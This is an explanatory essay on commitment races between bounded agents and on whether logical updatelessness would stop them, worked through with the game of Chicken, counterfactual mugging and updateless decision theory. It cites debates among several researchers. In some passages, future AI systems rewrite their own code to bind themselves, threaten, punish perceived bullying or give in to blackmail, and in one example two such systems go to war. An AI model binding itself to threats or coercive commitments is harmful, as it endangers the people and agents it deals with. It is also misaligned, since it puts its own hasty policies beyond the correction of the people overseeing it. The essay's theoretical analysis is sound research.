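# Logical updatelessness as a remedy for commitment races between bounded agents

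## Commitment races and what it means not to update

In a commitment race, each of several agents gains by binding its own later choices before it learns how the others have bound theirs, so they all bind themselves too early. The idea comes from game theory and decision theory. An agent is anything that chooses between actions by some rule, such as a person, a government or a computer program. A commitment binds an agent's later choices in a way that other agents can learn of or predict. Much of the writing on commitment races concerns future AI systems, since a program might bind itself by rewriting its own code, and another program might read that code or work out what the first will do.

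One proposed remedy is logical updatelessness. Roughly, a logically updateless agent does not let what it works out about other agents' commitments make it give way. Proponents hope that nobody would then gain by committing before it does. Critics reply that such an agent is still racing and has just found a way to start earlier.

### The game of Chicken

Two drivers, A and B, head towards each other on a narrow road. Each can dare (drive straight on) or swerve. The payoffs below follow the version of the game that *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) uses to study commitments made in ignorance. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second, and ε is a number between 0 and 1.

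| | B swerves | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | −ε, −ε | −1, 0 |
| A dares | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose A is a best-responder, an agent that takes the other's behaviour as given and chooses the action with the highest payoff. If B is going to dare, A can crash for −10 or swerve for −1, so A swerves. If B is going to swerve, A dares and gets 0 instead of −ε. If neither driver randomises, the game has two stable outcomes, in which one driver dares and the other swerves. Each driver prefers the outcome in which it dares, and the payoffs are symmetrical, so they give no reason to expect one outcome over the other. Equilibrium selection is the problem of determining which stable outcome the players will settle on.

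A commitment can settle who swerves. If A throws its steering wheel out of the window and B sees this, B knows that A will go straight. B's best reply is to swerve, which leaves A with 0 and B with −1. A has gained by removing one of its own options. This works only if B notices the commitment and responds by swerving to limit its losses. If B isn't looking, the commitment can't influence B, and A can no longer swerve to avoid a crash.

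If both drivers throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, each without knowing the other is doing so, they crash and get −10 each. This can happen even if each driver's choice is reasonable given what it believes. Let c be A's estimate of the probability that B has already committed to dare, and suppose that B will otherwise see A's commitment and swerve. Committing is then worth −10c to A. If B will dare when A holds back, holding back is worth −1, so A does better to commit whenever c is below one in ten.

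A friendlier view of B need not change the result. Suppose A believes that an uncommitted B would swerve if A did, and let ε = 0.5 and c = 0.05. Committing is still slightly better for A, at −0.5 against −0.525 for swerving. If B reasons the same way, both commit and each gets −10, whereas each would have got −0.5 if neither had committed.

### From a bargaining tactic to a race

Thomas Schelling described this tactic in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where a bargainer gains strength by visibly giving up the freedom to concede. Derek Parfit applied the idea to threats in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that among people who can read one another's dispositions and never act against their own interest, a person would benefit from becoming someone who always carries out threats, because everyone else would then submit. The others would then have reason to become people who always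 ignore threats. In a case Parfit describes, the two kinds meet by mistake, one makes a threat, the other ignores it, and both die.

These accounts mostly leave aside the question of when an agent should bind itself if it is still working out what to do. Kokotajlo (2019) focused on that question in *The Commitment Races problem* and gave the problem its name, while noting that people had been discussing it since at least 2009. His argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how the present situation came about. He writes that such agents are both bullies and cowards. They threaten whenever they expect the victim to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they fear for their reputation. Such an agent is close to the best-responder defined above, but it also looks for chances to make others respond to it.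 Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely dictate what the later ones do.

Repeated interaction solves only part of the problem. Kokotajlo points to the folk theorem, a family of game theory results showing that when players meet repeatedly and care enough about the future, a very wide range of outcomes can be stable. Even lopsided outcomes can be stable, because each player expects to be punished for departing from the pattern. An agent that threatens punishment early may therefore be able to choose the pattern. Kokotajlo grants that reputation softens bullying in most everyday cases, but it may not when the stakes are high or when the parties do not expect to face many others like themselves.

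### First in logical time

"First" here refers to logical time rather than clock time. Logical time is the order in which agents' choices depend on one another through reasoning and prediction. A moves before B in logical time if B's choice responds to what A will do, even if B acts on Monday and A on Tuesday. As Kokotajlo explains it, each agent learns about the others along its own timeline, and at any point on that timeline it submits to whatever commitments it has learned of so far.

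Macé and colleagues describe a version of Chicken in which the two orders differ. A predictor moves first, and Alice sees its move before making her own. But the predictor knows Alice perfectly, so before moving it works out how she would respond to either choice. If Alice best-responds, daring when the predictor swerves and swerving when it dares, the predictor dares and she gets −1. If she would dare whatever she saw, the predictor swerves and she gets 0, her best possible result. If she would copy the predictor's move, it also swerves, but she gets only −ε.

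Alice therefore moves first in logical time, even though the predictor moves first by the clock. Her policy of always daring works only because she would dare even if she saw the predictor dare, giving up the nine points that swerving would save her. In this simple game, she never has to give them up.

Moving second in logical time helps in some games and hurts in others. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who can compute the other's move wins every round. Moving second hurts in games like Chicken, where a known commitment changes the other side's best reply to the committer's benefit. Participants in the 2009 discussions noticed early that the weaker reasoner can, oddly, do better in such games. If B has enough computing power to run A's reasoning to the end, but A cannot do the same to B, then B learns what A will choose and accommodates it. Some took this as a sign of a mistake in the analysis,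 since an agent can always use less computing power than it has, so having more should never hurt. Others answered that the opponent might decide to think less for the same reasons, in which case neither would gain anything.

### Why bounded agents commit too soon

An agent with unlimited computing power would never commit before it had finished thinking. Real agents are bounded: they have limited computing power and learn the consequences of what they already know only gradually. A bounded agent therefore has to decide how long to think about the game, and about what other agents will do, before it binds itself. Thinking longer tends to make the commitment wiser, but also later in the sense that matters for the race.

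Kokotajlo argues that each agent weighs the value of further thought against the advantage of committing before the others, and that this advantage pushes every agent to commit earlier than would be best for them all. He compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to take a growing pot. Both gain if they leave it to grow, but each has a reason to take it one move before the other does.

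His worked example involves two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to resist bullying and punish it heavily. Their ideas of bullying differ slightly. One counts any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. The other counts any demand beyond the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. The two solutions differ in many bargaining problems. Years later the systems meet, each sees the other's demand as bullying, and they go to war, though neither had set out to exploit anyone. They could have avoided this by thinking a little more beforehand about what other reasonable agents might regard as fair.

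An obvious objection is that clever agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo answers that agents are under pressure to commit early, while they are still less clever than they will become, so they may miss things that would later seem obvious. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans. He replies that humans are bad at binding themselves, whereas an AI system might do so by altering its code, and might also find it easier to convince others that it had.

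The mechanism is clear enough in Chicken, and the arithmetic above shows that quite modest confidence is enough to trigger it. But the argument includes no estimate of how often real agents would be in that position, so its importance is hard to judge. Kokotajlo called his claims vaguely stated and weakly held, and said he was not certain that the problem was a big one, though in a note added in September 2020 he ranked it among the most important things to think about. The argument also depends on opponents giving way. An agent that expected mostly stubborn opponents would have much less reason to hurry.

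### Not updating on a coin

The first step in giving way is updating. An agent starts from a prior, the probabilities it holds before new information arrives. When it learns something, it revises those probabilities and then picks the action that looks best by the revised ones. This is plainly sensible in most circumstances. The case for ever doing otherwise usually begins with a thought experiment in Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009).

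A predictor, known to be honest and accurate, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the player for $100 and gives nothing in return. If it lands tails, the predictor works out whether the player would have paid on heads and, if so, hands over $1,000. (Nesov's prize was $10,000, and he had the two sides of the coin the other way round.) Before the toss, a player who could commit to paying would want to, because the commitment is worth

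½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450

in expectation, and refusing is worth nothing. Now suppose that the player heard nothing of the game until the coin had already landed heads. The $1,000 is out of reach, and handing over $100 brings no benefit at all. A player who updates on the coin therefore refuses. But a player who would refuse on heads is also one who gets nothing on tails.

An updateless agent pays, because it follows the policy that looks best from its prior, even after it has learned which situation it is in. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to everything the agent might observe or work out. Under the prior, heads and tails are still equally likely, and "pay on heads" is the better rule. People dispute whether it is rational to hand over money for the sake of a branch that did not happen, and Nesov ended by asking his readers whether it was an example of winning. The example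 does show that an agent that updates will sometimes want to commit itself in advance, and that an updateless agent has no need to.

An agent that doesn't update can still respond to what it sees, because its policy can specify one action for heads and another for tails. Wei Dai illustrated this when he proposed the first worked-out theory of this kind. An agent watches someone draw balls from an urn that holds five red and five white, and before each draw it states a probability that the next ball is red, under a scoring rule that rewards accuracy. The policy with the best average score, judged from before the first draw, is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls. An agent that updated after every draw would do the same. The two agents behave differently only where someone else's behaviour depends on what the agent would do in a situation other than the one it is in, as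 the predictor's does in counterfactual mugging and in Alice's game of Chicken.

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009) presents version 1.0 of updateless decision theory (UDT). Under UDT 1.0, an agent that receives an input chooses the output with the best expected consequences across all the possible worlds it cares about, without first discarding the worlds that the input seems to exclude. In February 2010, Dai published a repair, UDT 1.1, in which the agent chooses a whole policy at once, mapping every possible input to an output, and then looks up the action for the input it has received.

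### Not updating on a digit of pi

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, replaced the coin toss, whose outcome the agent learns by looking, with a fact that the agent could learn by calculating. The predictor announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is even, and so asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, the predictor would have paid out the prize, but only if the player would have given up the $100 on an even digit. A player who has not calculated the digit may reasonably treat odd and even as equally likely. With the stakes used above, committing to pay is then worth $450, as it was with the coin.

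A bounded agent has much the same reason to want to be a payer here as it had with the coin. The 2012 post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* shows this by giving the decision to a program's designer. An AI system that cannot compute the millionth digit of pi has to write a successor that will face the predictor and have all the computing power it needs. The system only has to decide whether the successor should pay if asked. This amounts to accepting or refusing a bet on the digit, with a large prize on one side and a small loss on the other, and the system should accept. The successor can easily compute the digit, and the answer may look as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4, but it must still pay, based on a probability that it now knows to be wrong.

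The coin and digit games distinguish two kinds of updatelessness. An agent with empirical updatelessness does not update on its observations of the world, but it uses everything it has computed. It pays when the coin lands heads, but refuses if it has calculated the digit and found it even, because it then knows there was never a prize to win. An agent with logical updatelessness does not update on the results of its own computations either, so it pays in both games. Dai's original theory does not specify which kind an agent should have. It relies on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to supply the agent's beliefs about mathematics, and Dai left the treatment of mathematical uncertainty as an open problem.

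There are two difficulties here, both discussed later. First, it is unclear whether anyone can draw a clean line between observing and computing. Second, although a coin could have landed the other way, it is hard to say what it means for a digit of pi to have been different.

### Predicting a commitment is a way of learning it

Suppose the two drivers are now in thick fog, so neither could see the other throw a steering wheel out of the window. But A has a copy of the program that drives B's car. A runs it, and the output is "dare". A has observed nothing new about the road, yet it now knows about B's commitment as surely as if it had seen B throw out the wheel. If A best-responds to what it knows, it swerves. If B's designer could foresee that A would run the program and then swerve, the designer had every reason to write a program that dares. Empirical updatelessness doesn't protect A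 here, because A learned of the commitment by computing.

Even without fully simulating B, A will revise its estimate of B's choice if it reasons about what drivers of B's type usually do or about the incentives in Chicken. This reasoning may make A more confident that B will dare, and so more inclined to give way. Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to commit early is worst in acausal bargaining, where agents that never communicate try to reach agreement by each predicting what the other would do. Other agents are in effect watching an agent's thoughts and basing their decisions on them, so the agent cannot bluff and is constantly tempted to commit before thinking further.

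The crudest defence is for an agent to refuse to model the other agent until it has made its own commitment. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI is artificial superintelligence) at first claimed that this made the other agent's influence easy to resist, but its author withdrew the claim within days after finding what he called a potentially fatal flaw. An agent that refuses to model the other also misses whatever it would have learned by doing so, including that the other agent had already committed and a crash was coming.

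A logically updateless agent may run B's program and think about B for as long as it likes, but it then acts on the policy that looked best before it did so. That policy may well tell it to swerve for some kinds of driver and dare against others. The agent does not give way merely because it has discovered that B will dare. Would the race stop if bounded agents declined in this way to update on what they compute about one another?

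## The case that updateless agents have no reason to race

Those who think the race would stop have mostly argued for it piecemeal, in online discussions. Put together, the argument has four steps:

1. Committing early pays only if the other agent will change its behaviour on learning of the commitment.
2. A logically updateless agent acts on the policy it would have chosen before it learned of the commitment, so a commitment made to exploit it gains nothing.
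3. The agent can work out that policy when the occasion arises, so it need not hurry to bind itself.
4. Among such agents, therefore, haste helps neither attack nor defence.

### Commitments need someone who gives way

If throwing out a steering wheel helps only because of how the other driver responds, the other driver may be able to remove that benefit. One reader of Kokotajlo's work suggested a blindfold. If A can't see whether B has thrown out its wheel, B has no reason to throw it out, and if both drivers wear blindfolds, both keep their wheels. Kokotajlo replied that B can still see A's blindfold, and may decide that it had better swerve. Putting on a blindfold is then much like making a commitment, so the drivers may race to do that instead.

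Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety who devised a relative of UDT called timeless decision theory, would have agents change how they respond to what they see. He thinks that commitment races happen only between agents that behave foolishly when they meet an apparently committed opponent. (His own rule for answering unfair offers comes up later.)

By the same arithmetic as in the first Chicken example, B should throw out its wheel only if it thinks A is more than 90% likely to give way. Kokotajlo accepts the general point. He has written that an agent has a very strong incentive to make aggressive commitments if it is confident others will give in, but that the incentive reverses if many of them have defences against exploitation. Threats then waste resources at best, and may start fights or lead the others to gang up on whoever makes them.

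This seems right about which strategies are beneficial. But B acts on its own estimate of how likely A is to give way, and that estimate may be wrong. An agent that never gives way removes an opponent's reason to race only if the opponent knows, or at least suspects, that it won't give way.

### Alice against a predictor that reads her

What does an agent gain by not updating? Take again the game in which a perfect predictor moves first but best-responds to Alice's whole policy. Macé and colleagues assume that Alice knows this. She has four policies to choose from, since each must cover both what she does on seeing the predictor swerve and what she does on seeing it dare. She scores each policy σ by its expected utility:

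U(σ) = Σ p(σ → o) × u(o)

Here o is a possible outcome, u(o) is Alice's payoff in it, and p(σ → o) is the probability of that outcome if she follows σ. The sum runs over all outcomes. Alice is certain how the predictor will respond to each policy, so each policy leads to one outcome, and she only has to find the predictor's best reply.

| Alice's policy | Predictor's payoff if it swerves | Predictor's payoff if it dares | What the predictor does | Alice's payoff |
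|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | −ε | 0 | dares | −1 |
| Dare if it swerves, swerve if it dares | −1 | 0 | dares | −1 |
| Swerve if it swerves, dare if it dares | −ε | −10 | swerves | −ε |
| Always dare | −1 | −10 | swerves | 0 |

Under the second policy, Alice swerves whenever the predictor dares, so the predictor gets 0 by daring and −1 by swerving, and it dares. Under the last policy, she always dares, so the predictor gets −10 by daring and −1 by swerving, and it swerves. An Alice who updates will follow the second policy, because swerving is the better action once she has seen the predictor dare.

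Suppose the predictor throws out its wheel before it has examined Alice. If she always dares, they crash, and the predictor gets −10 when it could have had −1. Nothing it might do earlier would get it more than −1 against this policy, so it gains nothing from a commitment meant to exploit her, as the second step requires.

But Alice also gets −10 in that crash. Kokotajlo has made a similar point about threats: nobody can exploit a rock, or an agent that never gives in, but others may still harm such an agent without benefiting. The second step is about whether the attacker profits, and attackers who don't profit can still do an agent a lot of harm.

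The predictor doesn't have to be perfect for Alice's policy to work. Suppose it misreads her with probability e, mistaking "always dare" for "swerve if it dares" or vice versa. Always daring is then worth −10e to her, since a misreading ends in a crash. Swerving when the predictor dares is worth −(1 − e), since a misreading makes the predictor swerve and gives her 0. Always daring is better when e is below 1/11, or about 9%.

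A harder case is an opponent that dares regardless of Alice's policy. Macé and colleagues call it the crazy predictor and suppose that Alice cannot tell it from the normal one. If p is her prior probability that she faces the crazy predictor, always daring has an expected payoff of −10p, while swerving when the predictor dares has a payoff of −1. She therefore does better to swerve if p is above 0.1. But then the normal predictor, which has read her policy, will also dare, and she will swerve for it.

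So the second step needs a qualification. Not updating ensures that Alice responds in the way that was best according to her prior. If her prior gives enough probability to drivers who would dare whatever she does, the best response is to give way, and an exploiter can profit by being indistinguishable from those drivers.

### Learning without giving way

An agent that gives way to whatever it learns has a reason to avoid learning, even though deliberate ignorance can end in a crash.

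Yudkowsky answers that an updateless agent never needs to remain ignorant of anything. On his account, when the agent learns something, it responds as its past self would have wanted it to in that branch of possibilities. Sometimes this means passing up the action that would be best if only the actual branch counted. But an updateless agent never accepted the actual branch alone as the standard for rational choice, so learning which branch it is in doesn't put it in conflict with its earlier self or with the versions of itself that would have learned something different. Yudkowsky therefore regards updatelessness as the kind of thinking that prevents information from harming an agent. He allows one exception, an opponent that punishes the agent specifically for having learned something, and he holds that such an opponent must itself lose by doing so.

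A policy can always prescribe the same action whatever the agent learns. Access to another fact therefore adds policies without removing any, so the best available policy, judged from the prior, can't get worse. This argument fails only if other agents treat the agent differently because it has the information, which is the exception Yudkowsky makes.

The extra policies can be worth a lot. Suppose the vehicle coming towards Alice may be a lorry whose steering and brakes have both failed, so that it will go straight on whatever her policy is and whatever she does. If she always dares, she hits the lorry and gets −10. If she finds out what kind of vehicle it is, she can swerve for broken lorries and dare against drivers who predict her, which gets her −1 against the lorry and still gets her 0 against the predictor. This would also solve the problem of the crazy predictor, provided that Alice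 can tell the types apart, but a predictor that can pass itself off as a broken lorry has a strong incentive to do so.

This argument measures harm by Alice's prior. If that prior is badly wrong about the drivers she will meet, the policy that looks best under it may actually do very badly.

### Committing after the fact

Alice had her policy ready before the predictor moved, but a bounded agent often won't have one ready because it hasn't yet thought about the situation it will face. The third step is meant to deal with this problem.

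In one blackmail case, a predictor that is nearly always right knows an embarrassing fact about a player and threatens to publish it unless the player pays $100. Making the threat is slightly bad for the predictor, so it would not have done so if it had expected a refusal. A player that could have committed in advance to refusing would have had good reason to do so, but this player had never thought about blackmail before the threat arrived.

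In an exchange with Kokotajlo, one commenter argued that updateless decision theory (UDT) lets an agent travel back in logical time. The player should ask what it would have committed to if it had thought of such letters before one came, but with the intelligence it has now, and then do that. It would have committed to refusing, so it refuses. If the predictor can foresee this reasoning, it has no motive to write to such players, including those that have never considered the matter. The player gets the benefit of an early commitment without having had to make one when it was less capable.

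The commenter described an agent's life as a tree that branches at every observation or decision that could have gone differently, given the agent's prior knowledge. Ideally the agent would analyse the whole tree in advance and choose the best commitment for every situation, but that is far too much work. Instead, it waits to see which branch it is on, then calculates what a complete analysis would have prescribed there, taking into account what others will have predicted about it. The updateless agent can therefore deal with dangers as they come up, whereas an agent that relied on ordinary commitments would have to anticipate each danger and make a separate commitment for it.

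An updateless agent may still need to make one commitment, which is to become updateless. The commenter suspected that even this was unnecessary, because an agent that acts updatelessly whenever it matters is already updateless in every sense that counts. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo treats the change as much more significant. He writes that going updateless is like making a bunch of commitments all at once, and that agents have strong incentives to do it as soon as they can.

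The commenter also admitted that an agent that works out its policy late is harder for others to read, which could be a serious drawback in some situations. The blackmailer can't look up a decision that the player has not yet made, so it has to reproduce the player's reasoning or guess from what it knows about similar players. If it is much less capable than the player, it may well guess wrong, and in the game above, always daring stopped being worthwhile once the predictor was wrong more than one time in eleven.

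This makes the third step harder to combine with the second. Alice's policy protected her because the predictor knew what she would do. A bounded agent could make itself easy to predict by adopting a simple, visible rule such as "never pay". But if it adopts the rule before thinking about the exceptions, it has made the kind of hasty commitment that the third step was supposed to make unnecessary.

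### How much knowledge to take back

Kokotajlo objects to the phrase "with the intelligence it has now". An agent's present intelligence includes its accumulated wisdom, such as the knowledge that threats of this kind happen and how often. The agent therefore has to decide which parts of its mind to remove when it imagines its earlier self. Kokotajlo had heard of various ways to do this, but as far as he could remember, none solved the problem. They kept either too much or too little of the agent's current knowledge.

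Both failures are easy to produce in Chicken. Suppose Alice has studied many drivers' programs and found that three in ten will dare whatever she does. She meets a driver, sees it dare, and cannot tell whether it is one of them. If her imagined earlier self knows the three-in-ten figure, it compares −3 for always daring with −1 for swerving when the other driver dares. It commits to swerving, so Alice swerves. Other drivers then have a reason to become unyielding early, because a larger share of unyielding drivers makes her more certain to swerve. In the extreme case, her imagined earlier self even knows the result of running the program she is facing, and its commitment becomes an ordinary best response.

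Suppose she ignores everything she has worked out about other drivers, and her earlier self guesses that only one in a hundred will dare regardless. Always daring then seems to lose her only 0.1 on average, so she commits to it. Against the drivers actually on the road, it loses her 3. Kokotajlo worries that an agent that ignores too much of what it has worked out will too often make commitments like this, which look stupid in retrospect.

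The tree suggests removing whatever knowledge could have turned out differently from the standpoint of the prior. This works fairly well for observations, since a player can disregard the fact that a coin landed heads and still keep its skill at arithmetic. With computations, the skill and the findings are much harder to separate. Alice thought about the game and worked out both why daring deters a predictor and that this particular driver will dare. She needs the first conclusion to choose a sensible policy, but she has to disregard the second to avoid giving way.

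Another suggestion is that an updateless agent should use its present intelligence to keep searching for better policies as it gets more time to think, judge them by a fixed prior, and always act on the best it has found so far. This is probably the best reading of the commenter's instruction. But the agent can't score "always dare" without estimating how other drivers would respond, and if it studies them to improve that estimate, it risks bringing back the knowledge it was supposed to leave out.

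Kokotajlo's evidence that this goes wrong in practice is thin. He says in *The Commitment Races problem* that he once resolved to be updateless and was later glad that he had been unable to commit himself. When readers asked what would have happened if he had succeeded, he had no clear example. He thought every version of updatelessness he knew of would have led him to some pretty disastrous behaviour, but he was not sure. His objection shows that the third step depends on a rule nobody has supplied, though it doesn't show that such a rule is impossible.

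The third step is the weakest of the four. The first holds, and the second holds when the opponent can read the agent's policy and can't pass for an opponent that would have dared anyway. Such an opponent has no reason to hurry. The updateless agent may still have a reason to hurry if it can't count on working out later what it should have decided earlier, or if others can read only the decisions it has already made. Alice did well by always daring because the predictor was willing to swerve, but if both drivers followed her policy, they would crash.

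## The case that updatelessness is itself the race

Suppose that both drivers are logically updateless and that neither has yet thought about the other in any detail. A can adopt a policy of daring no matter what it learns, or a policy of giving way if it learns that B will dare. Let q be A's prior probability that B has already committed to dare. A expects an uncommitted B to read its policy and choose the best reply. As in the case where Alice might have been facing the crazy predictor, daring is worth −10q and giving way is worth −1, so daring is better for A when q is below 1/10.

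If both drivers have q = 0.05, both dare. Each expects −0.5 from this policy, against −1 from giving way, and each gets −10.

The payoffs are the same as for drivers who throw out their steering wheels, but the updateless pair are worse off in one way. Ordinary drivers crash only if they commit without knowing about each other's commitment, because a driver that finds out in time will swerve. Updateless drivers may run each other's programs before they meet and learn exactly what will happen. Each could still save itself nine points by swerving, but neither does, because swerving looked like the worse policy from its prior.

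Critics of the remedy, including Kokotajlo, Abram Demski and Martín Soto, think that going updateless is just another way of running the commitment race. Demski and Soto have worked together on logical updatelessness.

### The moment of going updateless

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo says that going updateless is like making a bunch of commitments at once, but the remark doesn't specify which commitments. He has since explained that they depend on what the agent believes when it goes updateless. An agent that believes others will study it and cave in does best to make demands and punish refusal, while one that already believes somebody has committed to a demand does best to submit.

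In Chicken, if A goes updateless while its q is 0.05, it will dare from then on. Suppose A instead studies drivers for another day first, and q rises to 0.2 because B has committed in the meantime. A then fixes a policy of giving way. If B would have held off against a driver that was already updateless, A has lost a point by waiting. Macé and colleagues also expect a race to give every agent a reason to become updateless as soon as possible, because an agent that others know to be updateless has an advantage over agents that update. They worry that an early AI system might do so hastily, while its prior still omits important possibilities.

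A defender of the remedy can reply that the date of the change shouldn't matter, because an agent that goes updateless late could still act on its earlier prior, as in the suggestion that the agent travel back in logical time. But an agent deciding whether to rewrite itself judges the options by its present beliefs. If A already believes that B will dare, it will expect a policy of daring against B to end in a crash. A will want to stop updating from now on, but it has no reason to undo the updates it has already made.

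This version of the race therefore applies to agents that start out updating and later become updateless. An agent that was updateless from the beginning has no switch to make earlier. But it is stuck with its original prior, and two such agents can still crash.

### Deciding without looking

*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (Demski, 2019) made the fullest case against expecting updateless agents to coordinate. Demski had tended to regard UDT as the ideal, and to find other decision theories interesting mainly because nobody knew how to extend UDT beyond simple cases. He now thought that UDT's basic idea might be wrong, as well as its details.

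Demski agrees that an updateless agent does well against agents that update. It decides before them in logical time, so it can bully them or refuse to be bullied, and they have to adapt. But two updateless agents have to choose their policies at the same time. He compares this to people trying to coordinate by each writing a decision on a slip of paper without seeing the others', which is a bad way to coordinate. Agents that update may also have to move simultaneously, but they can use past experience to guess what the others will do.

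The ban on peeking also weakens the argument from deterrence. One reader of the essay defended UDT with the case of a clever driver that deliberately becomes a "madman", a driver that never swerves, because it expects UDT to swerve for madmen. The reader argued that UDT should crash into this driver on purpose, because if the clever driver could foresee the crash, it would never have become a madman. Another participant replied that this requires logical updatelessness, which UDT as it stood did not have and nobody knew how to implement in general.

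Even with logical updatelessness, the defence works only against a driver that looked before fixing its own policy. In the pair with q = 0.05, neither driver looked, so refusal deters neither of them, even though each may regard the other as an exploiter that it must refuse.

### A harder choice in less time

Demski describes an updateless agent as always trying to win a contest to be the "most meta". It doesn't want to look at any information until it has decided how best to use it. It would rather choose a policy than an action, and would rather shape how other agents arrive at their policies than respond to those policies. It wants the option of moving first in every game, since deciding early can't hurt if it can choose to decide later. It also wants to know how everyone else will react to whatever it does.

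Two such agents can't both have this. Each tries to work out how the other's behaviour depends on its own, but has to do even that without updating on what it finds. Demski calls the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

He adds that moving up a level makes the decision harder. A driver in Chicken has two actions to choose from but four policies. A driver that can distinguish ten kinds of opponent, and chooses separately whether to dare or swerve against each, has 1,024 policies, and each further kind doubles the number. Trying to commit early also leaves less time to choose, and it favours simple policies, because other agents can take a policy into account only if they can predict it.

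Choosing a policy is a little easier than the count of 1,024 policies suggests, because an agent can arrive at "always dare" without comparing them all. But a hurried agent is likely to settle on a policy that simple, and such policies make no exceptions for broken lorries or for drivers who have made the same choice.

Deciding later doesn't obviously solve this. An agent could adopt the policy of thinking for another hour and then choosing, but other drivers would see that it might still give way, and they would have an hour to commit against it. A separate problem is whether an agent with crude early beliefs could tell when waiting is worth that risk. This problem comes up again with methods for choosing policies early.

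### Finding out which equilibrium one is in

Chicken has two stable outcomes, and a driver needs some idea of which one the other driver expects. In most accounts, players reach a stable outcome by playing the game repeatedly. The repetition may be real or imagined, as in fictitious play, where each player imagines successive rounds and chooses its best reply to the other's record so far. Demski concludes that equilibrium selection seems to require learning. Agents can be brought into equilibrium without it, but the methods he had seen looked artificial.

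Learning can correct a bad estimate of how often others dare. Suppose that drivers repeatedly meet strangers on the road, that ε is 0.5, and that each driver dares or swerves without reading the other's policy. Daring is better than swerving as long as fewer than one in 19 of the others dare. If more dare, crashes make daring worse than swerving, and some drivers stop daring. The share of drivers who dare therefore tends towards one in 19, at which point about one meeting in 360 ends in a crash. A driver that fixed its policy before its first meeting gets no such correction.

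Demski supports the point with an example that seems to involve no learning. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other player's program will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate, by a result in logic called Löb's theorem, and this is one of the best available models of how updateless agents might come to trust each other. But Demski finds something like a repeated game in the computation of FairBot's choice, with FairBot playing a strategy known as grim trigger. It cooperates in the first imaginary round and continues until the other player defects, after which it never cooperates again.

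If even FairBot learns from imaginary rounds, then agents that refuse to learn from such rounds may have no way to arrive at cooperation. Demski says that this is far from a proof and that he is only conveying intuitions. The argument also creates a difficulty for his own side, because once agents treat a single meeting as one round of a longer game, the folk theorem applies and even very bad outcomes can be stable. The players may learn which equilibrium they are in without reaching a good one. For example, a driver might dare in the early imaginary rounds to teach the other to swerve. Demski admits that bad outcomes have been hard to avoid in the decision procedures people know how to write down.

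Another reader argued that no player of a multiplayer game can be best against all opponents. If a game has several equilibria and people aim at different ones, the best strategy depends on the opponent. He thought UDT solved part of the problem and people should try to solve more of it, though they could not solve all of it. Demski replied that he wasn't looking for a strategy that works against everyone. For an agent acting alone, decision theory can identify the best choice given the agent's uncertainty. He wanted something equally satisfying for games, and UDT didn't provide it.

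### Behind separate veils

Some moral theories ask people to choose principles from behind a veil of ignorance, as if they did not know which person they would be. An updateless agent does something similar when it pays in counterfactual mugging. This works well for a single agent because its selves in the heads and tails branches started from the same prior.

Two drivers behind the same veil would also do well. If each has an even chance of being A or B, both will want a joint plan with the highest average payoff, which never includes a crash. When ε is below 0.5, both should swerve. When it is above 0.5, they should toss a coin they can both see to decide who dares.

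But Demski sees no reason to assume that separate agents will construct the same veil, and says that UDT, by stepping behind one to coordinate with itself, fails to coordinate with others. People's assumptions are similar in practice because they have spent a long time learning about more or less the same world. An agent that sets aside what it has learned also loses what made its assumptions resemble those of other agents. It can't check whether the veils match, either, because it would have to look past its own to see what the others had chosen.

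Two agents can still fail to coordinate when their priors contain the same numbers. The drivers with q = 0.05 had identical estimates and crashed because of them. Neither knew that the other was choosing in the same way. Demski suggests that agents might do better if they first learned how to construct their veils, so that each veil accurately reflected the possibilities. Such veils would be more likely to match, but the agents would have to do some learning before they stopped updating.

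### What an action may depend on

In 2024 Soto argued that these difficulties come from a trade-off that no decision theory is likely to remove. An agent that lets its action depend on a piece of information can respond well to that information, but it also gives influence over its action to anyone who can control the information or predict its response. Alice's policy of swerving for broken lorries has both effects.

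An agent can commit to ignoring some facts while updating on others. With three pieces of information, it could choose among eight sets of facts to ignore, from none of them to all three. For example, it might ignore what it has computed about the other driver's choice but still use what it knows about the vehicle's brakes. Soto and Demski built a formal model of agents that learn about logic over time, hoping to combine the benefits of learning with those of not updating. Soto reports that the trade-off remained and that the model left open what an agent should update on.

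Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything and then deciding what to use, because the same problem arises for that decision. If the decision depends on everything the agent has learned, others can influence the agent through it. If it doesn't, the agent must have settled beforehand which information would count, and it is being updateless about the rest.

He concludes that no rule can determine, independently of an agent's beliefs, when its actions should depend on a given fact. In Chicken, for example, A should let its action depend on the discovery that B will dare if q is above 1/10, but not if it is below. At q = 0.2, the benefit of avoiding crashes outweighs what A loses through this dependence, but at 0.05 it doesn't. A can't decide by first finding out whether B has committed, because that is the discovery A is deciding whether to respond to.

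Yudkowsky was replying to Soto when he claimed that updatelessness keeps information from harming an agent. He took Soto to be describing agents that are afraid of information. Soto accepted Yudkowsky's description of updatelessness, and said that he had caricatured updateless agents in two places for illustration and that they can learn whatever they like. His argument was about how these agents decide in advance which information may affect their actions. Agents with different priors will decide this differently, and their policies may then clash.

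This answer seems adequate. The drivers with q = 0.05 can know everything about each other and still crash. Yudkowsky is right that information has harmed neither of them, since each still considers its policy the best one from its prior. But that claim is about each policy separately, and little follows from it about what happens when both drivers act on their policies.

### Whether greater intelligence would help

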